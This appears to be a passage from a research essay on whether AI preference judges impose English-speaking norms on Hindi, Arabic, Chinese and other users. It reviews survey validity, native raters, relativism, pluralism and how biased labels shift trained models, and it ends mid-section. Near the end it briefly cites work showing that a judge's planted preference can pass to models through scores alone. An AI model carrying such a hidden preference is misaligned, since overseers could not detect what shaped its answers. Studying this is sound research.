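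A second problem is that even a perfect record of someone's priorities would often leave open which answer they prefer. A model judged 95.3% of participants' answers consistent with the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, it still judged 84.5% consistent. Most answers would therefore fit either order.

The same problem affects attempts to improve models. Telling leading models to answer as members of a culture brought them closer to people's scores on the Hofstede questionnaire, but not consistently closer to people's priorities in the concrete questions. A developer who adjusted a judge until it matched a survey might see no improvement in its labels.

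### Differences within a country

A survey average can also misrepresent much of the country it describes. To measure this, Yao and colleagues scored each questionnaire item from 0 to 5 and averaged the items for each value. They then subtracted each person's mean over all ten values, so that people who agree with everything don't appear to hold every value strongly. The distance between two groups is the average absolute difference between their scores. If one group scored 0.4 higher on self-direction and 0.2 lower on tradition, the distance over those two values would be 0.3.

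Groups within a culture, defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity, differed by 0.306, compared with 0.354 between whole cultures. On this measure, using one subgroup to represent a country could distort the result nearly as much as using another country's population.

That comparison probably overstates how much the subgroups differ, because small samples differ more by chance. Suppose individual scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.8. Two samples of 150 people with identical values would still differ by about 0.07 on average, and two samples of 20 by about 0.20. Chance inflates the 0.306 figure but can't explain all of it, since demographic groups differed from the full sample more than random subsets of participants did.

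The choice of countries also matters, because all four are Asian, and China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian history. Imposition concerns the distance between local norms and those of English-speaking countries, and that distance could easily exceed 0.354. Re3Culture shows that "Korean values" is a rough average, but it does not show that Koreans and Americans differ too little to matter.

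### How stable a model's survey score is

The doubts so far concern people's survey answers, but giving the survey to a model raises another problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These trivial format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, measured as a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1 across the 15 countries compared.

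Their second test was closer to preference labelling. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models judged the letters. Comparing two letters instead of rating each separately significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six value dimensions. Asking for reasons first and changing the model's role from hiring manager to applicant or career coach each also significantly changed preferences on three dimensions, though not always the same three. A lean measured with pointwise scores may therefore be absent from pairwise labels, or the reverse.

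Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. The model favoured some countries over others when it had to choose, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when that option was available. They warn against inferring a fixed bias from forced choices. However, a preference judge usually has to pick a winner, so a preference that appears only in forced choices will still enter the training data.

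Matching people on one kind of value is also weak evidence of matching them on others. When the researchers grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups were little closer to those based on all six than random groups were. This held for both people's answers and the models'. So a judge that matches Egyptian opinion on individualism may still differ from it on authority.

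Khan and colleagues don't consider survey tests of models fundamentally invalid, and they acknowledge other researchers' arguments that models' preferences can be stable in narrow settings. Later results are mixed. Rewording also changed where Nguyen and Ahmad's mostly small or old models fell on the cultural map, but the recent models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed named countries fairly accurately. However, how a population would answer is a question of fact, and models may answer it more consistently than questions about their own opinions.

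Even a stable score can mislead if the only measure is its distance from a country's own score. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of the scales. If a model gives every country a score of 50, it will appear well aligned with a country whose true score is 52 and poorly aligned with one at 80, although it has adapted to neither.

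The instability is in the models' answers, and none of this shows that a survey describes Korea or Jordan inaccurately. A researcher can avoid part of the instability by comparing the human survey with a judge's actual labels.

### Who the native raters are

Native raters label the answers themselves, so their preferences don't have to be inferred from abstract values. But their labels represent a country only if the raters do. CARE's small pool of students and graduates is an obvious weakness, and much larger projects have a similar one.

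The largest dataset is Community Alignment, released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The Indian annotators worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. All the annotators received their instructions in English and had to write any explanations in English, and the recruiting company screened them for some knowledge of the language. The researchers warn that the labels may not represent places where nobody speaks English.

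| Indian annotators | Full sample (1,192) | Balanced subset (775) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 69% | 54% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 74% | 67% |
| Completed post-secondary education | 82% | 74% |

The researchers chose the balanced subset to correct for age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. They also wanted to represent AI users rather than India's whole population, so the sample skews young partly by design. Annotators over 55 were harder to retain because they often needed help by video call to use the labelling software.

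If English-speaking graduates hold views closer to American ones than other Hindi speakers do, their labels will make a judge look more accurate than it is. In the earlier invented example, Indian raters chose deference to parents 60% of the time and the judge chose it 30% of the time. If the researcher had recruited only people with good English, and they had chosen deference 45% of the time, the judge's apparent error would have fallen from 30 percentage points to 15.

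It is hard to recruit a broad range of native raters. Yao and colleagues first looked at Prolific, a platform many academics use to recruit participants, and found only dozens of people available in China and Singapore. They turned instead to local annotation companies, which gave them a wider range of ages and regions, but they still accepted only people with some familiarity with language models.

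### How much preferences vary

The Community Alignment paper also reports a separate survey with much better samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom," and chose among four answers: two leaning towards opposite values, a balanced one, and the default answer of a Llama model. Most prompts concerned the two axes of the cultural map.

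The main finding is that people's preferences vary far more than models' answers do. Within every country, individuals' average choices spread across all four corners of the map. A GPT-4o judge placed the English answers of 21 models on the same axes, and almost all fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both axes.

The models' shared lean is convincing, but the 41% figure is not. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the Llama default, which Americans did 61% of the time. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two axes. If these were split evenly, a typical American had about three choices left per axis, and a typical Indian had four or five. Averages of so few choices vary widely even if people pick at random. Each model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, so chance affects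 it less.

Random picks could even produce a figure close to the reported one. Suppose the models' lowest scores lie near the midpoint, as their positions on the map suggest. With three choices per axis, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, a person picking at random has a 17 in 27 chance of averaging at least 0.5:

(17 / 27)² ≈ 0.40

People presumably don't pick at random, but the 41% can't show how many of them want something that models fail to provide.

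The spread of preferences looked much the same in all five countries, a result that received less attention but matters more for whether judges impose their norms. The two axes also explained little of the difference between countries on these prompts. The researchers suggest this is because the requests were everyday and non-political. If Indians and Americans want the same answer to a request for travel advice, there is no national norm for a judge to impose. This supports the agreement view for ordinary requests, and it is also a reason not to assume that two countries far apart on the cultural map will want different answers.

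Leaving out the default answers also weakens the finding that the countries were alike, because how often people chose the default varied widely: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Indians may have chosen it less often because it usually leaned towards secular or self-expressive values. They may also have disliked its style or its Hindi translation.

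### Choices that nobody offered

Native raters can only choose among the answers in front of them. The same researchers give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but if every answer is secular, they have to pick a secular one. Their labels will then make it look as if they share the models' values.

Ordinary sampling often produces sets of answers that leave out some values. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, only 15% of the sets, averaged over the models, included one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned towards survival values. Asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment uses this method for most of its candidates. Many of the comparisons that found high agreement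 between judges and native speakers used models' ordinary answers, so part of that agreement may be due to a lack of answers with different values to choose from.

The choice of prompts can similarly hide norms. In Re3Culture, participants from the four countries picked broadly similar subjects but often different situations within them. Questions translated from English could cover "family" in every language and still miss the family disputes that matter to people in Seoul.

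### How much region explains

Ratings of harmful content offer another way to estimate how much people's judgements depend on where they live. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that recorded both their raters' demographics and countries, and found only eight.

For each dataset, they first fitted a model that treats a rating as the sum of several parts:

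rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remaining error

They then added the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar positions on the cultural map. The zone accounted for about 5% of the variation in strictness between raters on average, roughly as much as demographic details did. When the model already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, adding the zone still removed 4.64% of the variation. The improvement was statistically reliable in six of the eight datasets.

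One dataset, CulturalFrames, raises that average with a reduction of 18.5%, while the other seven average about 2.7%. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture saw their own set of images, so it is hard to separate differences between raters from differences between images.

Groups can differ noticeably on average even when group membership explains little of the variation between people. If two regions supplied equal numbers of raters and region explained 5% of the variation in strictness, their averages would differ by about 0.45 standard deviations. A random rater from the stricter region would be stricter than a random rater from the other about 63% of the time. Region would be a weak predictor of an individual's strictness, but a difference of that size could still change the majority verdict on close cases.

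General strictness, however, shifts all of a region's ratings by the same amount, so it hardly affects preference labels. The labels change only if regions disagree about particular answers, which Saakyan and colleagues examined separately. They divided raters among the four corners of the cultural map and found that, for about 10% of items, a majority in exactly one corner would probably consider the item unsafe. One such item was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive corner found it offensive, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive corner did.

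The share fell to about 3% under a stricter threshold, and some of the original 10% is probably noise, because a corner needed only three raters to count. If 30% of people everywhere found an item unsafe, at least two out of three raters would call it unsafe about 22% of the time, and the item could look culturally sensitive even if regions did not differ. The ratings also concern offence and harm, so neither percentage measures how often people would disagree about advice on marriage or work.

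Language models can't yet substitute for missing raters. Those in the study, whether fine-tuned or prompted, did not reliably predict how people in each region would judge an item.

### What people prefer and what they think others expect

Native raters' labels may also depend on whether they are asked which answer they prefer or which one their community would consider proper. Participants in Yao and colleagues' study described their own values, then the values they believed most people around them expected, even where they disagreed with those expectations. The two profiles were similar but not the same.

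Personal preferences mix shared norms with individual taste. Reports about the community overrepresent the most visible norms, may repeat stereotypes, and can lag behind changes in what people privately think.

Annotators are asked for different kinds of judgment in different datasets. Community Alignment's instructions include the heading "Personal Opinion Only" and tell annotators to ignore what others might value, while the Arabic ratings in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* concern community norms. A judge could do well on one kind of label and badly on the other without any change in its behaviour.

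Much can depend on this, as an invented example shows. A Korean user asks where a married couple should spend the autumn holiday. Answer A advises visiting the husband's parents, as is customary, and answer B advises the couple to do what suits them. The judge chooses A in 40% of such pairs.

| Question put to raters | Koreans choosing A | Americans choosing A | Shift index of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
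| Which answer do you prefer? | 35% | 20% | −0.33 |
| Which answer would most people around you consider proper? | 70% | 30% | 0.75 |

By the first standard:

(0.35 − 0.40) / (0.35 − 0.20) ≈ −0.33

The judge is slightly more traditional than the Koreans themselves, so there is no imposition. By the second:

(0.70 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.75

The same labels now look like a strong shift towards American norms. The comparison is fair only if raters in both countries answer the same question. Mixing the Korean raters' reports about their community with the American raters' personal preferences would give 0.6, which would have no clear meaning.

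The difference between what people value and what they think their community expects also affects judges that developers steer towards a local culture. Yao and colleagues had models answer a questionnaire as members of a community. In nearly all the cultures tested, the models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves. A judge told to apply Korean norms may do the same, and would then score well against labels based on community expectations while giving Korean users advice more traditional than they want. The models that gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than Japanese survey answers supported may have made this kind of mistake.

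## Whether a judge ought to follow local norms

Suppose researchers had sound local labels and found that a judge's choices clearly leaned towards American norms. They would have shown imposition, but not that anyone had done wrong. The argument from departure to wrong needs four premises:

1. On certain pairs, most native speakers prefer answer A.
2. The judge labels answer B as better, as most people in English-speaking countries would.
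3. A language model trained on these labels gives native speakers more answers like B.
4. An assistant ought to answer people by the norms of their own community.

The conclusion is that a developer who trains on these labels wrongs the people who use the assistant. Researchers can test the first three premises with surveys, labels from native speakers and training experiments. Only the fourth is a claim about what anyone ought to do, so someone could accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion.

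A narrower complaint doesn't depend on the fourth premise. If a developer says its labels record what Hindi speakers prefer, but they don't, that claim is false whichever norms are better.

### Three cases

The following invented requests test the moral premise. In each case, assume that most local raters prefer answer A, most American raters prefer answer B, and the two answers are equally well written.

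| Language | Request | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | A woman wants to marry a man her parents have rejected | Wait, and ask relatives to help win them over | The choice is hers, and here is how to go ahead without breaking off contact |
| Arabic | A gay man asks how to live with his feelings | The feelings are sinful and he should try to change | Nothing is wrong with him, and here is how to find people he can safely trust |
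| Chinese | An employee wants to criticise her employer over unpaid overtime | Raise it privately, so that her manager doesn't lose face | Raise it openly, together with colleagues |

Knowledge of local conditions matters whatever one thinks of the moral premise. Some Arabic-speaking countries criminalize same-sex relations, so advice to tell the whole family could put the man in danger. A judge that marks this advice down may be responding to the danger without sharing the norm behind it. The dispute is whether a judge that knows the local norm should also apply it.

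### What relativism can and can't support

People often defend local norms by saying that morality is relative, a claim that can mean three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) defines descriptive relativism as the factual claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than their agreements. Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) describes metaethical relativism as the doctrine that no single morality is true or most justified. Wong, who defends a form of this view, separates it from normative relativism, which holds that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality.

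Only normative relativism resembles the fourth premise. Surveys and native labels can at most support the descriptive claim that moral views differ between societies, and two societies may disagree because one of them is mistaken. Metaethical relativism doesn't imply tolerance either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some and false in others. In the more common version of the view, a moral judgement is true or false relative to the standards of whoever makes it. A developer in California could then assess the Hindi answers by Californian standards and consider its labels correct.

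Wong once proposed an extra principle to connect relativism with tolerance, which is that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. If societies have different standards of justification, fewer interferences pass this test. But answering a question is at most a weak form of interference, because the user asked and can ignore the reply. The principle also protects whoever receives the answer, so a developer who trained an assistant to give answer A in the Arabic case would have to justify it to the gay man, not only to his neighbours.

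Wong's later work combines relativism with universal limits. Any true morality must promote both cooperation and individual flourishing, but several moralities can do so, often by ranking the same values differently. By this standard, the Hindi and Chinese cases look like differences in priority that two sound moralities could settle differently. Answer A in the Arabic case is much less clearly within the limits.

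### Deference to the community

The best case for deferring to local norms rests on consent rather than relativism. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that morality into AI would impose it on people who reject it, and if the technology is powerful, this could become a form of domination. The same concern applies to judge models, since Hindi speakers, for example, have usually had no say in which model labelled the training data.

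Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that colonial rule changed what colonised peoples believed about right and wrong, and that a company repeats the process when it trains a model as if Western ethics were universally correct. Varshney prefers open models, which others can adapt. Jacaranda Health, for example, trained a version of Llama 2 further on Swahili text for users in East Africa. Varshney's moral argument draws on *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu concept in which right and wrong depend on context.

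The argument for deferring to local norms is most persuasive in the Hindi case, because the woman will have to live with her family's reaction, while the people whose norms shaped the judge will not suffer if the advice goes badly. The Chinese employee is in the same position with her job.

But a community seldom has one view. Varshney describes Hinduism as a tradition of argument that includes schools rejecting the Vedas, its foundational scriptures. A label that recorded only what most Hindi-speaking raters preferred would represent that tradition poorly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists the objection that relativism neglects diversity within a culture, and the same objection applies to deferring to a majority.

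In the Arabic case, following most of the community's raters would serve them but not the gay man, who belongs to the community too. Gabriel warns that automatically counting people's preferences about how others behave, including their sexuality, can restrict those others' freedom. Raters who pick answer A are choosing help for the man, not for themselves. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so a woman who has never expected a say in her marriage may prefer the answer that gives her none. A judge that scored 0 on the shift index in the Arabic case would endorse condemnation as often as local raters do, which is hard to call a success.

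It is also unclear which norms a judge should defer to when the user lives abroad. An Arabic speaker in Berlin lives under German law, may have parents in Cairo, and may spend most of his time with other migrants. Each of these groups could count as his community. If he writes in Arabic and doesn't mention where he lives, the judge has no evidence that more than one community's norms could apply.

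### A floor of basic rights

Some people hold that certain standards, usually human rights, apply whatever the majority thinks. Gabriel argues that minimum standards of this kind needn't be domination, because people can support the same rights for different reasons. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. *UDHRBench* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act, a UNESCO recommendation and a Council of Europe convention all make international human-rights law the benchmark for AI systems.

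The agreement has never been complete. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on universal rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. Some anthropologists have since campaigned for human rights.

The floor does little to settle the three cases. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so an answer telling the Hindi speaker to marry someone against her will would fail. Answer A only advises patience, so both answers pass. The Declaration also protects free expression and fair working conditions, but advising an employee to complain privately violates neither. The floor would make the most difference in the Arabic case, but agreement about it is also weakest there. The Declaration doesn't mention sexual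 orientation, and although UN human-rights bodies treat discrimination against gay people as a violation, many governments reject that reading.

Gabriel also notes that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of an AI system. An assistant that disapproves of a user isn't persecuting him in the way a government can. Using human rights as a minimum standard can rule out the worst answers, but it often gives a judge no way to rank the rest.

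Judges that follow local values might violate human rights more often. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) had five older models answer the World Values Survey, and three models assessed whether each answer violated a human-rights article. They report that models with less Western values produced 2% to 4% more violations, but their figures support this only when those models are compared with GPT-4.

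| Model | Fit to Western countries' values | Violations of the Universal Declaration | Violations of the Southeast Asian (ASEAN) declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | High | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | High | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3 | High | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | Low | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | Low | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Measured against the Universal Declaration, Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5, and both less Western models did better than GPT-3.5 when measured against the ASEAN declaration. Some answers show a real conflict, such as those agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. But the totals don't show that a model has to become more Western to respect rights.

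A developer who adopts a floor also has to check that the judge applies it in every language, because a judge that applies it in English may not do so in Hindi. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. Most of the models endorsed the restrictions significantly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5's average endorsement was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation of the scenarios and replies may explain part of the difference, and results about government policy may not carry over to advice about a family or an employer.

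### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer might try to avoid choosing between local and foreign norms by making room for both. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways to do this:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
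- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully reflecting whichever perspective someone specifies, such as the user's own.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

They define these as properties of a model's answers, but each also suggests a rule for labelling. A judge could reward the answer that covers the reasonable views, reward the one that fits the user's stated values, or choose A as often as the population does. The shift index measures how far a judge departs from the last rule.

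| Kind of pluralism | Hindi case | Arabic case | Chinese case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explain both waiting and going ahead | Explain how to live as a gay man, and perhaps also the view that he should change | Explain both private and open criticism |
| Steerable | Follow the weight she gives to family approval | Follow his own view of his sexuality and faith | Follow the weight she gives to her job and to the principle |
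| Distributional | Advise waiting as often as the population would | Condemn him as often as the population would | Advise privacy as often as the population would |

Overton pluralism works well for the Hindi and Chinese questions, where a thoughtful friend might also describe both options. The Arabic case depends on what counts as reasonable. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can count as reasonable because significant parts of the population agree with it, so condemnation would qualify. They allow further restrictions, such as safety, but a developer who uses one to exclude condemnation is applying a floor. They also warn that listing views side by side can create a false balance.

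Distributional pluralism gives the worst result for the gay man. If 80% of the population preferred answer A, eight in ten men who asked would receive it, chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that this approach repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It is mainly useful for simulating populations and designing surveys, where the purpose is to reproduce the spread of opinion.

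The result also depends on the population chosen. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a developer must state whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Gay Arabic speakers would presumably give the man very different advice from Arabic speakers in general.

Steerable pluralism suits minorities and people living abroad best because it relies on what users say about themselves, not on their language. But many people ask for advice without describing their values, and a judge that guesses those values from their language may apply a stereotype. The developer still needs a default for such requests.

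### Who chose the standard

Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles instead of looking for the correct values. A standard could then be legitimate even for people who dislike it. Whether a judge is at fault would depend partly on how it was chosen. If a company picked a judge without consulting anyone, the judge's labels could match Hindi speakers' preferences and still lack their authority. A Hindi-speaking women's organisation might instead choose a judge because it favoured independence from parents. Its labels could depart from the majority's norms, but no outsider would have imposed that choice.

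One fair method is to consider what principles people would choose behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the gay man, his father or a stranger would probably reject answer A, because the man would lose far more from condemnation than a stranger would lose from his acceptance. The Hindi case is harder because someone who might be the daughter or one of the parents would want protection against force, but could accept either waiting or going ahead.

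Real votes and consultations have the advantage that people take part in them. But they bring back the problem of majorities, since a vote among all Arabic speakers might well favour answer A. Gabriel also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's work, which showed that every rule for combining individual rankings violates at least one of a few mild conditions. Somebody also has to decide who can take part, including whether Arabic speakers in Berlin can.

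Existing efforts fall well short of a global agreement. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, in which companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. People can at least dispute a published standard, such as the charter in *Apertus*, more easily than the unexamined preferences of a commercial judge.

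### No label is neutral

Each of these positions requires the developer to take a side, and many developers would rather not. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can't avoid it, because even a moderate position is a position and inaction tends to favour the stronger side. If the assistant gives the Hindi speaker a noncommittal reply, her parents' refusal stands. If it declines to discuss the Arabic speaker's question, he is left with the beliefs of the people around him. A judge that rewards such replies also favours a side, even if its labels look cautious.

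Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ways of life flourish. A developer who instructs a judge to favour neither parents nor children is neutral in aim, but the judge's labels will still make one kind of advice more common.

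Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they don't conclude that it is worthless. A judge might therefore come closer to neutrality by recording something other than a single winner. If 60 of 100 Hindi-speaking raters choose A and 40 choose B, for example, it could record that split.

| Record | What it preserves |
|---|---|
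| One label: A | The majority's choice |
| A tie | Nothing about which answer had more support |
| A soft label: 60% A, 40% B | The overall split |
| Separate labels for each group | Who disagreed with whom |

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) favours treating labelling as a problem of collective choice when disagreement is legitimate, and notes that soft labels can preserve that disagreement. Separate labels for each group preserve more, because they also show which groups disagree. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite a survey of young Malaysians in which 49% favoured keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and 48% favoured treating all races and religions equally. The privileges were supported by 73% of Malay respondents, while 65% of those from East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

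Chua and colleagues also tested whether choosing one winner discards acceptable answers. Each of 107 prompts had three answers, and three of the 20 Malaysian participants rated each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, which shows that people often find several answers acceptable when they don't have to pick one. It doesn't show that different groups had different standards. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support.

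Judges don't reliably declare a tie when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a prompted judge pairs that several people had already labelled. In one dataset, the judge named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs people largely agreed on and 73.8% of those that divided them. In another, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Most of the human disagreements were about length, format, an unclear request or the like, so the study doesn't show how judges treat conflicts between norms.

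The same researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that a wide range would signal disagreement. They measured how well the models told pairs that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard reward models scored slightly below 0.5, and the best new ones scored 0.62 and 0.65 on the two datasets. A developer who relied on the new models would still miss many of the disagreements.

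Even a perfect record of disagreement wouldn't be neutral in the Arabic case. Supporters of a rights floor would reject a tie because it treats condemning the man as no worse than helping him, and supporters of deference would object that it overrules the majority. Separate labels for each group would let the developer postpone the choice, but somebody would still have to decide which group's label applies when a man writes in Arabic without saying where he lives or what he believes.

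## What the labels do to a trained model and how they can be corrected

The argument that imposition wrongs users holds only if a model trained on a judge's labels gives people more of the answers the judge favoured. This may not always happen, because most preference pairs don't concern norms and training methods differ in how much they let labels change a model.

### Better judges and better models

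Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, trained the same language model 17 times, using a different reward model to score its answers each time. They then tested the trained models on three multilingual benchmarks of cultural questions. The reward models' accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' results (r-squared above 0.6). Scores on M-RewardBench, the translated general benchmark, accounted for less than 10%, which could easily be chance.

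In a second experiment, which involved no training, twenty reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to every prompt. CARB scores again predicted the results much better than M-RewardBench scores did, so a developer can't rely on general scores to choose a judge for cultural questions.

The experiments are weaker evidence about values because the three outcome benchmarks mostly test knowledge. GPT-4o also graded the answers on two of them. The 17 reward models had different base models and training data, so something other than cultural accuracy may have caused part of the correlation.

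### Native labels against translated ones

Guo and colleagues compared sources of labels by training four small models with DPO. One training set was CARE, with its native ratings. Two others, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, were translations of general English sets with synthetic labels. HelpSteer3 was also general, but it had human labels and wasn't translated from English. For 150 new questions per culture, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answer with a human reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for three of the models.

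| Training data | Llama, Chinese | Llama, Arabic | Gemma, Chinese | Gemma, Arabic | Qwen, Chinese | Qwen, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.78 | 3.30 | 6.49 | 5.33 | 7.29 | 4.62 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 4.16 | 3.88 | 6.38 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| OpenOrca, translated | 3.26 | 3.46 | 6.26 | 5.56 | 7.43 | 4.88 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3.28 | – | 6.13 | – | 7.00 | – |
| CARE | 4.89 | 3.87 | 6.90 | 5.85 | 7.61 | 5.06 |

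With Mistral included, CARE beat translated UltraFeedback in seven of eight comparisons and tied for Llama in Arabic. Its average lead was about 0.26 points.

The native labels may not explain all of the improvement, because CARE's questions are about culture and UltraFeedback's mostly aren't. HelpSteer3 also had human labels, yet three of the four models answered Chinese questions worse after training on it.

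A comparison with a method called MAPO comes closer to separating the effect of the labels from that of the questions. It used the same models and CARE's questions, but the preference signals came from the models themselves. The native labels did better in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language, but their average lead was only about 0.12 points. MAPO also differs from DPO in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the small lead suggests that a developer could get much of CARE's benefit by choosing questions about local culture, whoever labels the answers.

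Using GPT-4o as the scorer could hide a bias it shares with the trained model. If training moved the model's advice towards norms that GPT-4o also favours, the model's scores would stay the same or even rise. The reference answers limit this problem for factual questions about customs, but a request for personal advice may have no single correct answer to compare with.

Labels also add little if a model lacks the knowledge to write a good answer. Training on CARE's Japanese pairs raised Llama's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 3.11. A version of Llama with further training on Japanese text scored 5.69 before training on those pairs and 6.01 afterwards.

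### What happens when the labels are reversed

Bhatia and colleagues measured models' values before and after training, and one of their experiments directly tested whether a model trained on slanted labels picks up the slant. For each of 9,453 prompts on subjects such as immigration, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and another opposing it. The researchers then made two versions of the data, one marking every supporting answer as better and the other marking every opposing answer as better. The prompts and answers were identical in both versions, so only the labels could explain a difference between the trained models.

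When the labels favoured support, DPO raised a small Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 53 percentage points. SimPO, a variant that doesn't use a frozen copy of the model as a baseline, raised it by 15 points. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model, left it unchanged. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because it had rarely given opposing answers before training. PPO again had almost no effect.

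The researchers attribute PPO's result to a penalty that discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible solution for PPO satisfies:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The invented Hindi example shows how much β matters. Indian raters chose the answer advising deference to parents 60% of the time, and the judge chose it 30% of the time. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either kind of advice and is trained until it reaches the best solution.

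| Penalty strength β | Deference after training on Indian labels | Deference after training on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Under 0.1% |

A weak penalty turns a 30-point difference in the labels into one of nearly 100 points in the advice. Real training usually stops well before this limit, as PPO's result suggests, but Bhatia and colleagues found that weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. Two developers using the same judge could therefore end up with very different assistants if they set different penalties.

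Their pairs were much more one-sided than ordinary preference data. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised the probability of supporting immigration by 2 points, while SimPO raised it by 18, about as much as on the one-sided pairs. PPO raised it by 11, so the penalty may not fully explain why PPO had no effect on the one-sided pairs. But public preference data still contains many pairs that differ in values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) takes 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, 196,000 in total, from existing datasets. In each pair, one answer clearly fits the value better. A judge that consistently favoured one side on such pairs could shift a model even if those pairs were a small part of the training data.

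A judge's preference may also spread through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that small models could pick up a judge's planted preference from its scores alone. The shifts were small, and Kim and Choi detected none with judges from another model family.

Bhatia and colleagues show that biased labels can change a model's values, but they used English prompts and models with at most eight billion parameters, and they set the labels themselves. To test whether judges impose their norms, researchers would instead have an ordinary judge label Hindi or Arabic response pairs that differ in norms, train a model on those labels, and have native speakers compare the model's advice before and after training.

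### Having the judge write local criteria

Training a judge on new labels may not fully correct it, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept some preferences from their base models even when trained on identical labels. Zhang and colleagues instead changed how the judge reaches its verdict. In their method, Think-as-Locals, the judge first writes down what a good answer should contain in the culture concerned and then compares the two answers. For a question about visiting a Japanese home, it might write that the answer should mention taking off shoes.

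The judge learns this by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines two parts:

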